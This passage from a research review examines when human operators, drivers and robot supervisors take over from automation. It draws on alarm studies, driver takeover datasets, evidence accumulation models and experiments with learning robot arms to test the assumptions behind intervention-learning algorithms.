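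| Alarm setting | Faults caught | False alarms per 10,000 readings | Chance of a fault after an alarm | Chance of a fault during silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 93% | 3,055 | 3% | 0.1% |
| Strict | 31% | 61 | 33% | 0.7% |

The operator in Sorkin and Woods's model has information besides the alarm. An operator with only the alarm should respond every time it sounds, at either setting, if a miss is still 50 times as bad as a false alarm. This is true even though 97% of alarms at the sensitive setting are false.

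Real operators often respond to fewer alarms than this. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who does this responds to a quarter of them and, unless they can tell which ones are true, ignores three-quarters of the faults the alarm detected.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that false alarms are common because designers set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, so as to miss as few critical events as possible. Frequent false alarms make operators respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" phenomenon. The effect does not always appear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally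 often despite different false-alarm rates. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that the danger may disappear after an early alert, which turns a correct warning into a false one and reduces compliance with the next. A longer time budget may thus improve the response to one alert but weaken the response to later ones.

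Misses are harder for operators to learn from because they trigger no alert. Zuniga's participants, for example, did not check more when their aid missed more. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people did adjust, catching more of an automatic system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people working by hand.

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than operators can handle them. Industry guidance commonly sets the threshold at ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had needed half a minute of one person's attention, the two of them could have handled 44. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* lists closely connected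 equipment among the causes of nuisance alarms, alarms that are inappropriate in their context. In a flood, an unanswered alarm is almost no evidence of whether the operator thought it was justified.

### Where judgement remains

People can still answer a request late, refuse it, or take over when they did not need to. Refusing is less dangerous than it may seem, because the UN regulation for Level 3 cars requires a car whose driver does not respond to start a manoeuvre that minimises the risk (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022). *PADA-AD Test*, the paper that describes this rule, presents a standard simulator test that gives drivers 8 seconds to take over. In four of its 12 scenarios, nothing in the way requires a lane change. These scenarios test whether drivers look before they swerve, but not whether they would decline the request, since they have to take over in all 12.

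Drivers may also wait because taking over early could mean taking the blame for an accident. Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, note that the law is unclear about who is liable between the takeover request and the deadline, a period of 10 seconds in Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system. In a log, this delay would look like a slow reaction.

In one study, researchers asked 500 students, half by video and half in writing, to imagine a car that would either go over a cliff, killing the driver, or hit a group of pedestrians. When the car was going to sacrifice the driver, 88.2% said they would take over, compared with 59.4% when it was going to sacrifice the pedestrians. Among respondents who wanted the outcome the car had already chosen, 77.4% said they would still take over in the first case and 34.3% in the second.

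For these people, their own action and the car's have equal value, so the value-threshold rule predicts no takeover. They may have wanted to make the decision themselves, or not have wanted to leave their lives to a machine. The dilemma was imaginary and the respondents were young, so the percentages should not be applied to real drivers. But the result shows that who is at risk and who would be responsible can affect whether people take over, separately from how well the machine is doing.

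Feng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, surveyed 277 drivers and found that those who trusted automated cars less had a stronger intention to take over. Drivers with less confidence in their own driving also trusted the car less, and so were more inclined to take over. Lee and Moray's plant operators, by contrast, moved towards manual control when they were more self-confident. The drivers answered a questionnaire after watching a 28-second video, so they may have been expressing general unease about the technology.

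Feng and colleagues also cite reports to California's motor vehicle department for 2018, in which Uber attributed 64,363 of 70,165 manual interventions (about 92%) to drivers' "excessive caution". An algorithm that counted every intervention as evidence of bad driving by the car would be learning mostly from caution.

### Learning from requested takeovers

An agent that can ask for help needs to distinguish the takeovers it requested from those it did not. An unprompted takeover has no request from which to time the person's response, as Wang and Zhou (2026) note in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. When the agent does ask, the log records exactly when, and the learner should use that time.

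Suppose a robot that acts ten times a second asks for help at step 100, and the operator takes over at step 127. Expert Intervention Learning with a 15-step window would label steps 112 to 126 as bad, although they all come after the request. It would label every earlier step as good enough, including those that led the robot into trouble. RLIF would penalise only step 126, and with a discount factor of 0.99, value learning would give the request a value of −0.77. If the robot decides when to ask, it could learn to ask less often, unless not asking would have led to a similar penalty.

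It would be more sensible not to treat a requested takeover as criticism at all, because the operator did what the robot asked. Their later actions can still show the robot how to handle the situation, though the accelerations reported by Gold and colleagues and the collisions reported by Sun and colleagues suggest giving less weight to the first few seconds. The operator's response can also indicate whether the request was needed. If they carry on as the robot would have and hand control straight back, it was probably unnecessary. If they do not respond, they may have judged that the robot could cope, but they may also have missed the signal or been busy with another one.

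Requests also change what it means when the operator does not take over. An operator who relies on the robot to ask will stop checking, so the absence of a takeover mainly shows that the robot did not ask. Suppose the robot detects its own faults as well as the strict alarm does, and the operator steps in only on request. The robot then misses 69% of its faults, nobody takes over, and an algorithm that makes the silence assumption labels all the missed faults as good behaviour. Recording whether the operator was watching would help to separate approval from reliance.

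## When do drivers take over without being asked?

Drivers using cruise control or Level 2 assistance have to watch the road and decide for themselves when to take over. The timing of these takeovers therefore reveals more about the driver's judgement than the timing of a response to a takeover request. Closing in on the car ahead is a convenient case to study because speeds and distances largely determine what the driver sees.

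### A boundary in what the driver perceives

Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, propose that drivers take over from cruise control when what they perceive crosses a boundary. In their theory, drivers manage speed with three skills: holding a chosen speed, following another car at a chosen distance, and braking to avoid a collision. Adaptive cruise control automates the first two. The driver keeps watching and takes over when neither is good enough for the situation.

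Goodrich and Boer draw the boundary between braking and letting the system carry on with two quantities, looming and time headway, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 25 m/s and closing at 10 m/s on a slower one. When the gap is 40 metres, the headway is 1.6 seconds and looming is 0.25 per second. If the car were closing at 5 m/s from 20 metres away, looming would be the same but the headway would be only 0.8 seconds. The shorter the headway, the less looming it takes to make the driver brake, so a driver might brake at 20 metres but let the system carry on at 40.

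Goodrich and Boer used a driving simulator to find the boundary between situations that drivers leave to cruise control and situations in which they brake. Participants drove with ordinary cruise control set to 20 m/s. At random intervals another car cut in, and the driver had to judge whether the cruise control could cope. From these trials, Goodrich and Boer calculated two scores for any situation. The acceptability score is the share of non-braking cases in which looming was at least as high as in that situation. The unacceptability score is the share of braking cases in which the headway was at least as long. If the two scores count equally, the driver brakes when unacceptability is higher than acceptability, for example when they are 60% and 20%.

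Goodrich and Boer then chose the relative weight of the two scores that best separated braking from not braking. The resulting boundary classified over 85% of the cases correctly, but these were the same cases they had used to choose the weight. In a second experiment, professional drivers approached a real car from behind on a test track, and the method produced one false alarm and no misses. They were driving by hand, so the experiment tested whether the boundary predicts braking, not takeover.

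This boundary resembles the permitted set in HG-DAgger. It depends on the traffic situation, and the driver never compares the car's next action with their own. This simplification suits ordinary cruise control, which ignores other cars, because the driver knows that it will not brake. With an adaptive system, the driver has to guess whether it will brake.

Goodrich and Boer argue that takeovers are easiest when the system's limits coincide with the driver's own boundary between following and braking, because drivers already know how that boundary looks. If the system also does some of the braking, its limits move to a point where drivers have no such experience. Goodrich and Boer cite a 1995 simulator study by Nilsson of adaptive cruise control with limited braking, in which users expected too much of the system. Most waited for a warning before stepping in, a strategy Goodrich and Boer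 call "wait and see". Reduced alertness could not explain the collisions that followed.

### Evidence that builds up

A boundary of this kind makes the decision instantaneous, so the driver's response depends only on what they see at that moment. In an evidence accumulation model the driver needs time as well. The standard equation is

dE = μ dt + σ dW

where E is the evidence gathered so far and dE is its change over a short time dt. The drift, μ, is the strength of the evidence at that moment. The last term is noise, a random amount that differs from moment to moment and whose typical size depends on σ. The driver acts when E reaches a boundary, a. Gao and Lee's model of plant operators works in a similar way, with preference in place of evidence and two boundaries instead of one. In traffic the drift usually changes during the decision, because the situation does.

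This model is easier to compare with a simple threshold if we leave out the noise. Suppose one driver brakes as soon as looming, the rate at which the gap shrinks relative to its size, reaches 0.25 per second. A second driver adds up looming over time, starting from zero, and brakes when the total reaches ln 1.5, or about 0.41. That total is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the starting gap to the current gap, so the second driver brakes when the gap has shrunk to two-thirds of its starting size, whatever the closing speed.

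| Situation | Driver with a threshold of 0.25 | Driver who accumulates to ln 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 60 m, closing at 10 m/s | Brakes after 2 s, at 40 m | Brakes after 2 s, at 40 m |
| A car appears 40 m ahead, closing at 10 m/s | Brakes at once, at 40 m | Brakes after 1.33 s, at 26.7 m |
| Gap of 60 m, closing at 5 m/s | Brakes after 8 s, at 20 m | Brakes after 4 s, at 40 m |

The two drivers are indistinguishable in the gradual approach at 10 m/s. But when a car cuts in at 40 metres, looming is already 0.25, so the driver with the threshold brakes immediately. The other driver has not gathered any evidence yet. By the time they brake, looming has risen to 0.375 and the braking needed to avoid contact has risen from 1.25 to 1.9 m/s².

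A driver who looks up from a phone when the gap is 40 metres is in the same position as one who sees a car cut in at 40 metres. If the approach began at 60 metres, the log of speeds and gaps would match the first row of the table, yet the driver with the phone would brake 13 metres later than the driver in that row. The difference comes from when the driver began watching, which few takeover logs record.

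A simulated driver who adds up looming without limit would also brake when most people would see no reason to. If a car were closing at only 1 m/s from 60 metres, this driver would brake after 20 seconds, with a time to collision of 40 seconds. Modellers often add a leak, which makes old evidence fade, so that weak evidence never reaches the boundary.

### Accumulation against its rivals

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that used accumulation models for people braking, steering, overtaking or crossing a road. Seven compared accumulation with a fixed threshold on what the person sees. Of these, five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement, and one favoured the threshold. In one of the five, Goodridge and colleagues (2023) found that drivers approaching a bend began to steer earlier or later depending on how fast their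 error was growing, which accumulation predicts but a fixed threshold does not.

The score of five out of seven is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the five studies compared patterns in the data without fitting either model, and two used the same dataset. The other three share an author, who also co-wrote the review. Bontje and colleagues disclose that the reviewers had co-authored 23 of the 28 publications.

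Accumulation models do not generally outperform other kinds of models. Xue, Markkula, Yan and Merat (2018) found that accumulators fitted braking behaviour better than looming thresholds did, but an ordinary regression fitted better still. Accumulation models reproduced the shape of car-following behaviour well, but usually did not have the smallest errors at each point. The earliest model in the review, from 2014, reproduced braking behind a slowing car but braked too early behind stationary ones. Adding up looming would tend to cause that error, because a driver can see a stationary car from far off and has a long time to gather evidence.

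Researchers also disagree about the boundary. Some models lower it as time runs out, so that a driver under pressure needs less evidence. Lowering the boundary improved the fit in some studies of crossing and turning but made no difference in others. Fourteen of the publications fitted a single set of parameters to everyone's data, so they cannot show whether one person needs more evidence than another.

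Bontje and colleagues excluded takeovers from automation, so nearly all of this evidence is about people who were already in control, watching the road for their own purposes, and did not have to predict what a machine would do. The review does cite newer work on automated cars, including a study by Nie and colleagues (2026) that applies an accumulation model to driver-initiated takeovers at bottlenecks. That study examines the influence of the car's driving strategy and the time to arrival.

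### Distrust as the evidence

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, use a model by Kamaraj and Lee in which the evidence is distrust. It grows with the difference between how the car drives and how the driver would drive:

distrust now = distrust before + drift × difference in driving + noise

The difference is a weighted sum of three parts: how much the car's following distance differs from the driver's own, how much its relative speed does, and how late the driver expects to arrive. The driver takes over when distrust passes a threshold.

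To fit the model, Zhong and colleagues had 48 people drive a simulated highway by hand, then with aggressive and conservative automation. Drivers could switch modes at any time. The researchers asked them to imagine a trip to a work meeting and paid a bonus for arriving within three minutes without crashing or speeding while driving by hand. They report 34 takeovers in 48 automated scenarios, 19 from the conservative automation and 15 from the aggressive one. Takeovers rose sharply between 30 and 50 seconds into the drive, while the cars were recovering from a slowdown by the car ahead.

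The model is close to the value-threshold rule, because the driver compares the machine's behaviour with their own. But it counts only how much the two differ, not which is better. In the model, a driver who likes a 30-metre gap builds up as much distrust of a car that keeps 40 metres as of one that keeps 20. If a driver took over from a car that drove safely but differently from them, a learning algorithm would treat the takeover as evidence of a fault.

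Also, every difference between the car's driving and the user's adds to distrust in this model, and distrust falls only by chance. So in the model, a car that drives even slightly differently from its user will eventually provoke a takeover, however well it performs. But Lee and Moray's plant operators regained trust after a fault had gone. The lack of recovery may not matter much here, since the model covers only the first takeover in a three-minute drive.

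The fit provides less information about individual drivers than the equation implies. Drivers whose distrust grew quickly (a fast drift) also tolerated more of it before taking over (a high threshold). The two largely offset each other, so these drivers took over at about the same time as those whose distrust grew slowly and who tolerated little. The data also provided almost no information about drivers' initial distrust.

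### Takeovers on real roads

The largest source of direct evidence is ADAS-TO, a dataset Wang and Zhou released in November 2026. It contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About two-thirds of the recordings come from manufacturers' assistance systems, and the rest from openpilot, an open-source system that controls the car itself. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance disengaged, and includes speeds, distances, pedal and steering data, and video of the road.

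Wang and Zhou wanted to study how drivers respond to the car's behaviour, so they first removed the takeovers that drivers made for reasons of their own. Software flagged likely turns, lane changes and stops, and reviewers then checked the video.

| What the driver was doing | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 | 19% |
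| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unclear or unusual | 254 | 2% |

After a final check, 6,206 takeovers remained. Sixty per cent of the original 16,446 were turns, lane changes or stops. Stops at red lights fit the value-threshold rule well enough, since a car that cannot detect the light would drive through it. Turns and lane changes, which made up 41% of the total, mostly don't fit the rule. Goodrich and Boer had already distinguished switches that circumstances force on a driver from discretionary ones, such as deciding to overtake after following a car contentedly for a long time. Their boundary describes only forced switches.

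Even people with video find it hard to tell the kinds of takeover apart. When the research team labelled 325 recordings again without seeing the first labels, the two sets agreed on 79%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53. Anyone working only from a robot's log of states, actions and takeovers would have to sort the takeovers much more roughly.

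In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to do so before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, less than one step for a robot that acts ten times a second. The logged time of a takeover is therefore usually close to the driver's first movement, but it does not show when the driver first thought something was wrong.

Taking over did not end the danger at once. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

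That does not mean these drivers acted too late. Suppose a driver takes over 40 metres behind the slower car, closing at 10 m/s, and immediately brakes at 2 m/s². The gap stops shrinking at 15 metres. But time to collision falls for the first 1.1 seconds, from 4.0 to 3.9 seconds, because the gap at first shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed. Time to collision is therefore a poor measure of a driver's recovery in its first second, and an algorithm that used it to judge the driver would mark good braking as bad.

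### Closing faster than a person would

Wang and Zhou then tested whether drivers take over when the car closes in faster than a person would let it. They fitted a formula for human braking to 822 cases in which the driver took over and kept following the same car for at least five seconds:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

with speed in m/s, gap in metres and braking in m/s². The response begins after a delay of 0.34 seconds. To judge the assistance, they start the formula from the car's real state one second earlier and calculate how much looming a human driver would have let develop. Excess looming is the amount by which the real figure is higher.

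For the car 60 metres behind the slower one, the formula gives braking of about 2.4 m/s². If the car does nothing for a second, the gap falls to 50 metres and looming rises to 0.2 per second. If the driver had followed the formula, the gap would be nearly 51 metres and looming about 0.165. Excess looming is the difference between the two looming values, roughly 0.035 per second.

Wang and Zhou tested whether excess looming leads to takeovers by comparing episodes in which the driver took over with episodes in which the car also closed on another car but the driver left the system on. They took the comparison episodes from the same drives, with no takeover within 60 seconds, and aimed to match starting speeds to within 5 m/s. They followed each episode for at most three seconds. The main analysis excluded takeover episodes in which the driver had touched the controls in the three seconds before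 the car began closing, leaving 1,887 episodes and 308 takeovers.

After controlling for current looming, its rate of change and the closing speed, each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second. In the example the odds would nearly double, but excess looming is rarely that large. It was below 0.015 per second in nine out of ten quarter-second intervals, and the odds at that level are less than 25% higher than at the median.

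Weaknesses in the matching could affect the size of this figure. Wang and Zhou had to relax the matching limit on speed for 37% of the comparison episodes, and these still began at a higher median speed than the takeovers (22.5 m/s against 17.2), though the model adjusts for speed. They took the comparison episodes from ten-second stretches in which the driver touched nothing, a stricter rule than the one for takeovers. Each comparison also began at the first suitable approach, whereas a takeover episode began with the approach still under way when the driver took over. The comparisons are therefore calmer than ordinary driving. The figure also depends on which takeovers are counted. Restoring the episodes in which the driver had already touched the controls gave 631 takeovers and an increase in odds of about 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). Keeping only takeovers that had a comparison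 from the same drive gave almost the same result.

Excess looming is the closest real-traffic equivalent of the value gap in the rule, because it compares what the automation did with what a person would have done. However, the person in the formula is an average driver who has just taken over. The result is also an association, and it cannot show what an individual driver expected the car to do.

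### Watching the hazard and not acting

ADAS-TO contains only moments when somebody took over, so it leaves out cases in which the system failed and the driver did nothing or acted too late. In a silent failure, the automation can no longer handle the situation but gives no signal, so the driver has to notice the failure without help.

Some of the takeovers in ADAS-TO probably followed failures of this kind. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with a sign of danger, such as hard braking or a time to collision below two seconds. In 323 the car was closing rapidly on the one ahead, and in 97 of these the car ahead was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the system's recorded data. The recordings do not show whether a sensor or another component was at fault. In one example the assistance barely changed the car's speed for most of the approach and slowed it only late, and the driver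 then braked sharply. Two standard models of human car-following, given the same data, would have started slowing earlier.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track for about 30 minutes, and then the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one of them crashed into the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

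An accumulation model can describe why drivers who are watching the road still brake late, if their expectations affect the drift. The drift is the average rate at which evidence builds up. In braking models by Svärd and colleagues, which Bontje and colleagues review, the evidence is the looming the driver sees minus the looming they expected. If a car appears 40 metres ahead, closing at 10 m/s, a driver who relies on the automation to deal with half of the looming and counts only the rest as evidence brakes at 17.8 metres instead of 26.7. A driver who counts only a tenth of the looming reaches the boundary for braking with 70 centimetres left, despite watching the whole approach.

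Long periods of reliable automation would make such expectations more common. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza) lists delayed responses to conflicts among the effects of automation found in simulator experiments. Nilsson's drivers, who waited for a warning, behaved similarly more than twenty years before Victor's. A model in which drivers take over when the value gap passes a threshold can produce the same crashes, but only if it uses the value the driver expects from the machine's action, as MILE does and RLIF's simulated operator does not.

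### The rule's assumptions on the road

The value assumption holds as a tendency. Takeovers become more likely as the car closes in faster than a person would, but turns and lane changes make up two-fifths of all takeovers, and even the rest are only partly predictable from the approach. At a false-alarm rate of about 5% on the comparison episodes, Wang and Zhou's full model detected 48% of the takeovers (a d' of about 1.6). Drivers began 15 of the 308 takeovers by pressing the accelerator, which suggests that some thought the car was too slow. RLIF needs only a correlation between takeovers and bad behaviour, and the data show one after the planned manoeuvres are removed.

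The momentary assumption fails in principle, since most of the direct comparisons in Bontje and colleagues' review favour accumulation. But on real roads, the immediate past adds little to prediction. Wang and Zhou score a model by how often it gives a higher risk to a quarter-second with a takeover than to one without. Their model scored 75.6% without excess looming, which summarises the previous second, and 76.5% with it. Adding a second of past speeds and distances instead did not improve the score. The last second of an approach may therefore matter less to a learning algorithm than the longer history behind a driver's expectations, which Victor's drivers had built up over half an hour.

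Experience appears to change the threshold for taking over. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, tested 64 drivers in a simulator, half with less than a year of driving experience and half with at least three years. Each completed eight takeovers that varied in speed, lighting and the visual motion of the scene. The experienced drivers had higher and more stable decision boundaries, so they needed more evidence before acting. Drivers who had read that the system was less reliable responded sooner. In the model, the difference comes from a shorter delay outside the decision, such as the time needed to see the hazard and move.

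These results fit the claim that one threshold does not suit everyone. However, Sheng and colleagues decided in advance that experience would affect the boundary and reliability would affect the delay, so the study cannot rule out that experienced drivers gather evidence more slowly or that warnings about reliability lower the boundary. Their account also covers takeovers after a request, so the finding may not fully apply to unprompted ones.

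The assumption that a driver's silence means approval holds up worst. If a driver watches the car approach a stationary object and does nothing before the impact, Expert Intervention Learning labels the whole approach as good enough. RLIF in effect does the same unless the designer adds a separate penalty for crashing. Silence is even weaker evidence of approval when the driver looks away. Svärd and colleagues' model fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when it gave looming less weight during glances away from the road, so a driver who glances away repeatedly takes longer to intervene against the same behaviour.

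It is fairly accurate to assume that drivers take over promptly if they are watching and do not expect the car to cope. Their delay is probably shorter than the average of 2.72 seconds that drivers take after a request. In the cut-in example, the accumulating driver brakes after 1.33 seconds, or 13 steps at ten steps a second. A 15-step window would cover those steps and two from before the other car appeared, when the automated car had done nothing wrong. If the driver counted only half of the looming, the delay would grow to 22 steps, and the window would miss the first seven, including the moment when the automated car should have started to brake.

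## Do people who supervise learning robots follow the value-threshold rule?

Driving assistance behaves much the same from day to day, whereas a robot in training often fails at first and improves while its operator watches. Researchers designed intervention-learning algorithms for learning robots, so takeovers from these robots test the value-threshold rule most directly. Only a few small studies have examined these takeovers. They suggest that people respond to poor behaviour, but judge it over time and by what they expect the robot to do next, rather than by its current action.

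### Eight people and a robot arm

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely while each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks. As they watched, the robot learned through HIL-SERL, a method that adds the operator's corrections to the robot's own experience. Participants saw the arm from two camera angles and could take control at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps.

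To judge the robot's actions, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each task until it performed well and used its value function as a reference. The agent received a reward only for success, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the value of a state depends on how many steps remain. If the reward is 1, a state 30 steps from success has a value of 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, and a state 21 steps from success has a value of 0.81.

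The ratio between the values of the robot's action and the best action was nearly the same whether or not people took over, although the value-threshold rule predicts a larger gap when they did. The two cases differed in progress, the change in the value of the state over the preceding steps. Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a fall in value for every participant and every task.

### Why a single action reveals so little

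Suppose the robot hovers in place 30 steps from success. Each hovering action wastes one step, so it is worth 0.99³¹ while the best action is worth 0.99³⁰, a difference of 1%. Under RLIF's relative rule, with its factor of 0.97, a single action has to waste four steps to trigger an intervention, so even if the robot hovered for a minute, the simulated operator would step in only by chance.

The difference is so small because the reference value of an action assumes that everything afterwards goes as well as possible. Someone watching a stuck robot has no reason to assume this. They are choosing between taking over, which is worth up to 0.74, and leaving the robot in charge, which is worth 0 if it would hover forever. The gap between these values is large, so the value-threshold rule predicts a takeover.

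The operator cannot know what the robot will do next, but its recent progress is good evidence. The finding therefore contradicts the momentary assumption more than the value assumption. People may well take over because the robot is doing badly at the task, but judge this from more than its current state and action.

### A rule based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a simulated supervisor. With the settings they fitted, its rule is

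probability of takeover = 0.599 if V(now) − V(nine steps ago) < −0.158, and 0.377 otherwise

where V is the reference value of the state. They tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, kept the pair that best predicted real takeovers, and used it for all participants and tasks.

This is still a threshold on value, but it applies to a change over time instead of a gap between two actions. The threshold is negative, so a stall does not cross it. In the example, a robot that went from 22 to 44 steps away from success within nine steps would just about cross it. Dropping an object might have that effect, but hovering would not. The fitted rule therefore detects setbacks, although Teegavarapu and colleagues describe their finding as people stepping in when progress stalls.

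The other probability, 0.377, is high for a robot that is doing well. If it applied independently at every step, the supervisor would take over within five steps about 91% of the time.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how well the rule predicted takeovers in held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

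| Simulated supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress rule | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Threshold on the value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random takeovers at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress rule did best, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. The random model's precision should roughly equal the share of steps that count as takeovers. On that basis, the progress rule gave false alarms on about 26% of the steps that don't count as takeovers, which gives a sensitivity (d') of 0.9. The threshold on the current action had a d' of 0.3.

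A simulated supervisor can still be useful if it leads researchers to the right algorithm. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by having four participants supervise six learning algorithms on two tasks, 48 runs in total, and ranking the algorithms by final success rate. They repeated the training with each simulated supervisor. Only the progress rule exactly reproduced the ranking from human supervision (rank correlation 1.0). The threshold on the current action favoured HG-DAgger, which copies the operator's corrections, and HIL-SERL improved with random takeovers.

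If every order were equally likely, an exact match would happen by chance once in 720 times. But two of the six algorithms were versions of Q-OIL, the method Teegavarapu and colleagues were proposing, and two others, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn in the time available. The order of those two failures means little, and swapping them would have lowered the correlation only to 0.94. With four supervisors and two tasks, a repeat of the study could also produce a different ranking.

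### Instructions and borrowed values

The participants had instructions to step in when the robot's behaviour was unsuccessful or it was making too little progress, which may partly explain why they stepped in after poor progress. The instructions did not specify a length of time or an amount of progress, so the participants decided those themselves.

Instructions can even reverse the relationship between bad behaviour and takeovers. The operator in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) followed a written procedure:

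1. For the first three to five attempts, take over and complete the task.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
3. If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier on the next attempt, where the deviation began.
4. After five failures in a row, do the whole task by hand.

The procedure exists because letting the robot explore often worked better than guiding it frequently. In its second step, the supervisor does not take over when the robot behaves worst, which breaks the silence assumption.

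The Q-OIL study also used the trained agent's values instead of the participants'. There can be several good ways to do a task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants' corrections often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, even though both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. A participant who expects a grasp from the left may think a robot approaching from the right is lost.

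Errors in the reference values could also exaggerate the contrast between the two measures. A 2% error would hide a 1% difference between two actions but would matter much less for a large fall over nine steps. The current action may therefore affect people's decisions more than the comparison suggests.

### How good the corrections were

The value-threshold rule requires the operator's action to be better than the robot's. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps to success after a given action by the number after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Participants' corrections scored 3.16 on average, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations of the task. If the best action leaves 20 steps, a correction with the average score leaves about 63. The average may overstate the typical loss, because a few wasted steps near the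 end of a task produce a large ratio.

In 83% of the stretches when people were in control, they also made slower progress towards success than the reference agent would have, and in 30% the robot ended up further from success.

The most direct test of the rule compares the person's action with the robot's. By the reference values, the person's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so at least 30% of corrections did not fit the rule even with the threshold set at zero. These participants may have misjudged their own skill, like the plant operators whose self-confidence did not match their ability. They may also have chosen good actions that the reference agent had rarely tried and so undervalued.

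*ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, also treats corrections as mixed in quality, because humanoids are hard to control remotely. The takeovers may still have been necessary because, as RLIF assumes, people may recognise a mistake they cannot correct well.

### Parents and children

The choice between taking over and leaving a learner in charge also arises between parents and children. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *When Bayesians take over*, model a parent who watches a child struggle with a task and decides every second whether to wait or take over. The parent does not know how likely the child is to succeed, so they start with a guess, p, and lower it after every failure. In words, their equation is

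value of waiting = −(cost of time) + p × (reward if the child succeeds) + (1 − p) × (value of the next decision)

The parent takes over when waiting is worth less than taking over.

Suppose taking over is worth 0, a success by the child is worth 1, and each attempt subtracts 0.15. The parent then takes over once p, the child's chance of success, falls below 0.15. Suppose also that the parent starts at p = 1/2 and lowers it with each failure, to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. They take over after the fifth failure, when p is 1/7. A parent who starts at 1/4 and lowers it to 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 takes over after the third. If learning makes the child's own success worth 2, the parent who started at 1/2 takes over after the 12th failure.

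Every failure in this example is identical, and the parent always compares the same two values. The decision changes because the parent's belief changes. The model therefore keeps the value assumption and a threshold but drops the momentary assumption, which is also the most natural reading of the Q-OIL result. Teegavarapu and colleagues cite the model in support of their finding.

Shachnai and colleagues tested the model with 60 parents and their four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum. The children had to put on hockey clothes, which took 11 steps, and the researchers counted how many steps the parents did for them. Half the parents had read a note saying that getting dressed teaches children life skills, and the other half had read one that did not mention learning. Parents took over more when they thought their child was less capable and when the step was harder. They took over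 less when they had read about learning. Difficulty made no clear difference to parents who thought their child was highly capable.

These results support the idea that people weigh an expected value when they decide to take over. They are weaker evidence that patience runs out as in the model, because the study did not analyse when during a step the parent took over. Parents also rated their child's ability after the task, so taking over often may have lowered their ratings.

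The reward for learning may matter for robots too. Someone who wants a robot to learn has a reason to let it struggle, and the written procedure for operators required them to do so. If that reward adds to the value of waiting, a takeover depends on both how badly the robot is doing and what the operator hopes it will learn.

### A safety boundary in the supervisor's head

Supervisors' beliefs also matter when the robot isn't learning and the only question is whether it will crash. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, assumed that a supervisor has a mental picture of how sharply a robot can turn. This picture determines a safe set, the positions from which the supervisor believes the robot could still avoid an obstacle. In their model, the supervisor takes over when the robot seems about to leave this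 set, with some margin and random error.

In their simulation, the robots moved at 3 units per second and could turn at up to 1 radian per second, so the tightest turn had a radius of 3 units. A supervisor who thinks the limit is 0.75 radians per second expects a radius of 4 and will step in earlier.

Twelve participants first drove a robot for a minute, then watched robots head towards obstacles and chose when to step in. McPherson and colleagues used these choices to find the turning limit and margin that best explained each person's takeovers. Of 440 takeovers, 397 came while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle. An algorithm that treated every takeover as evidence of dangerous driving would be wrong in 90% of cases.

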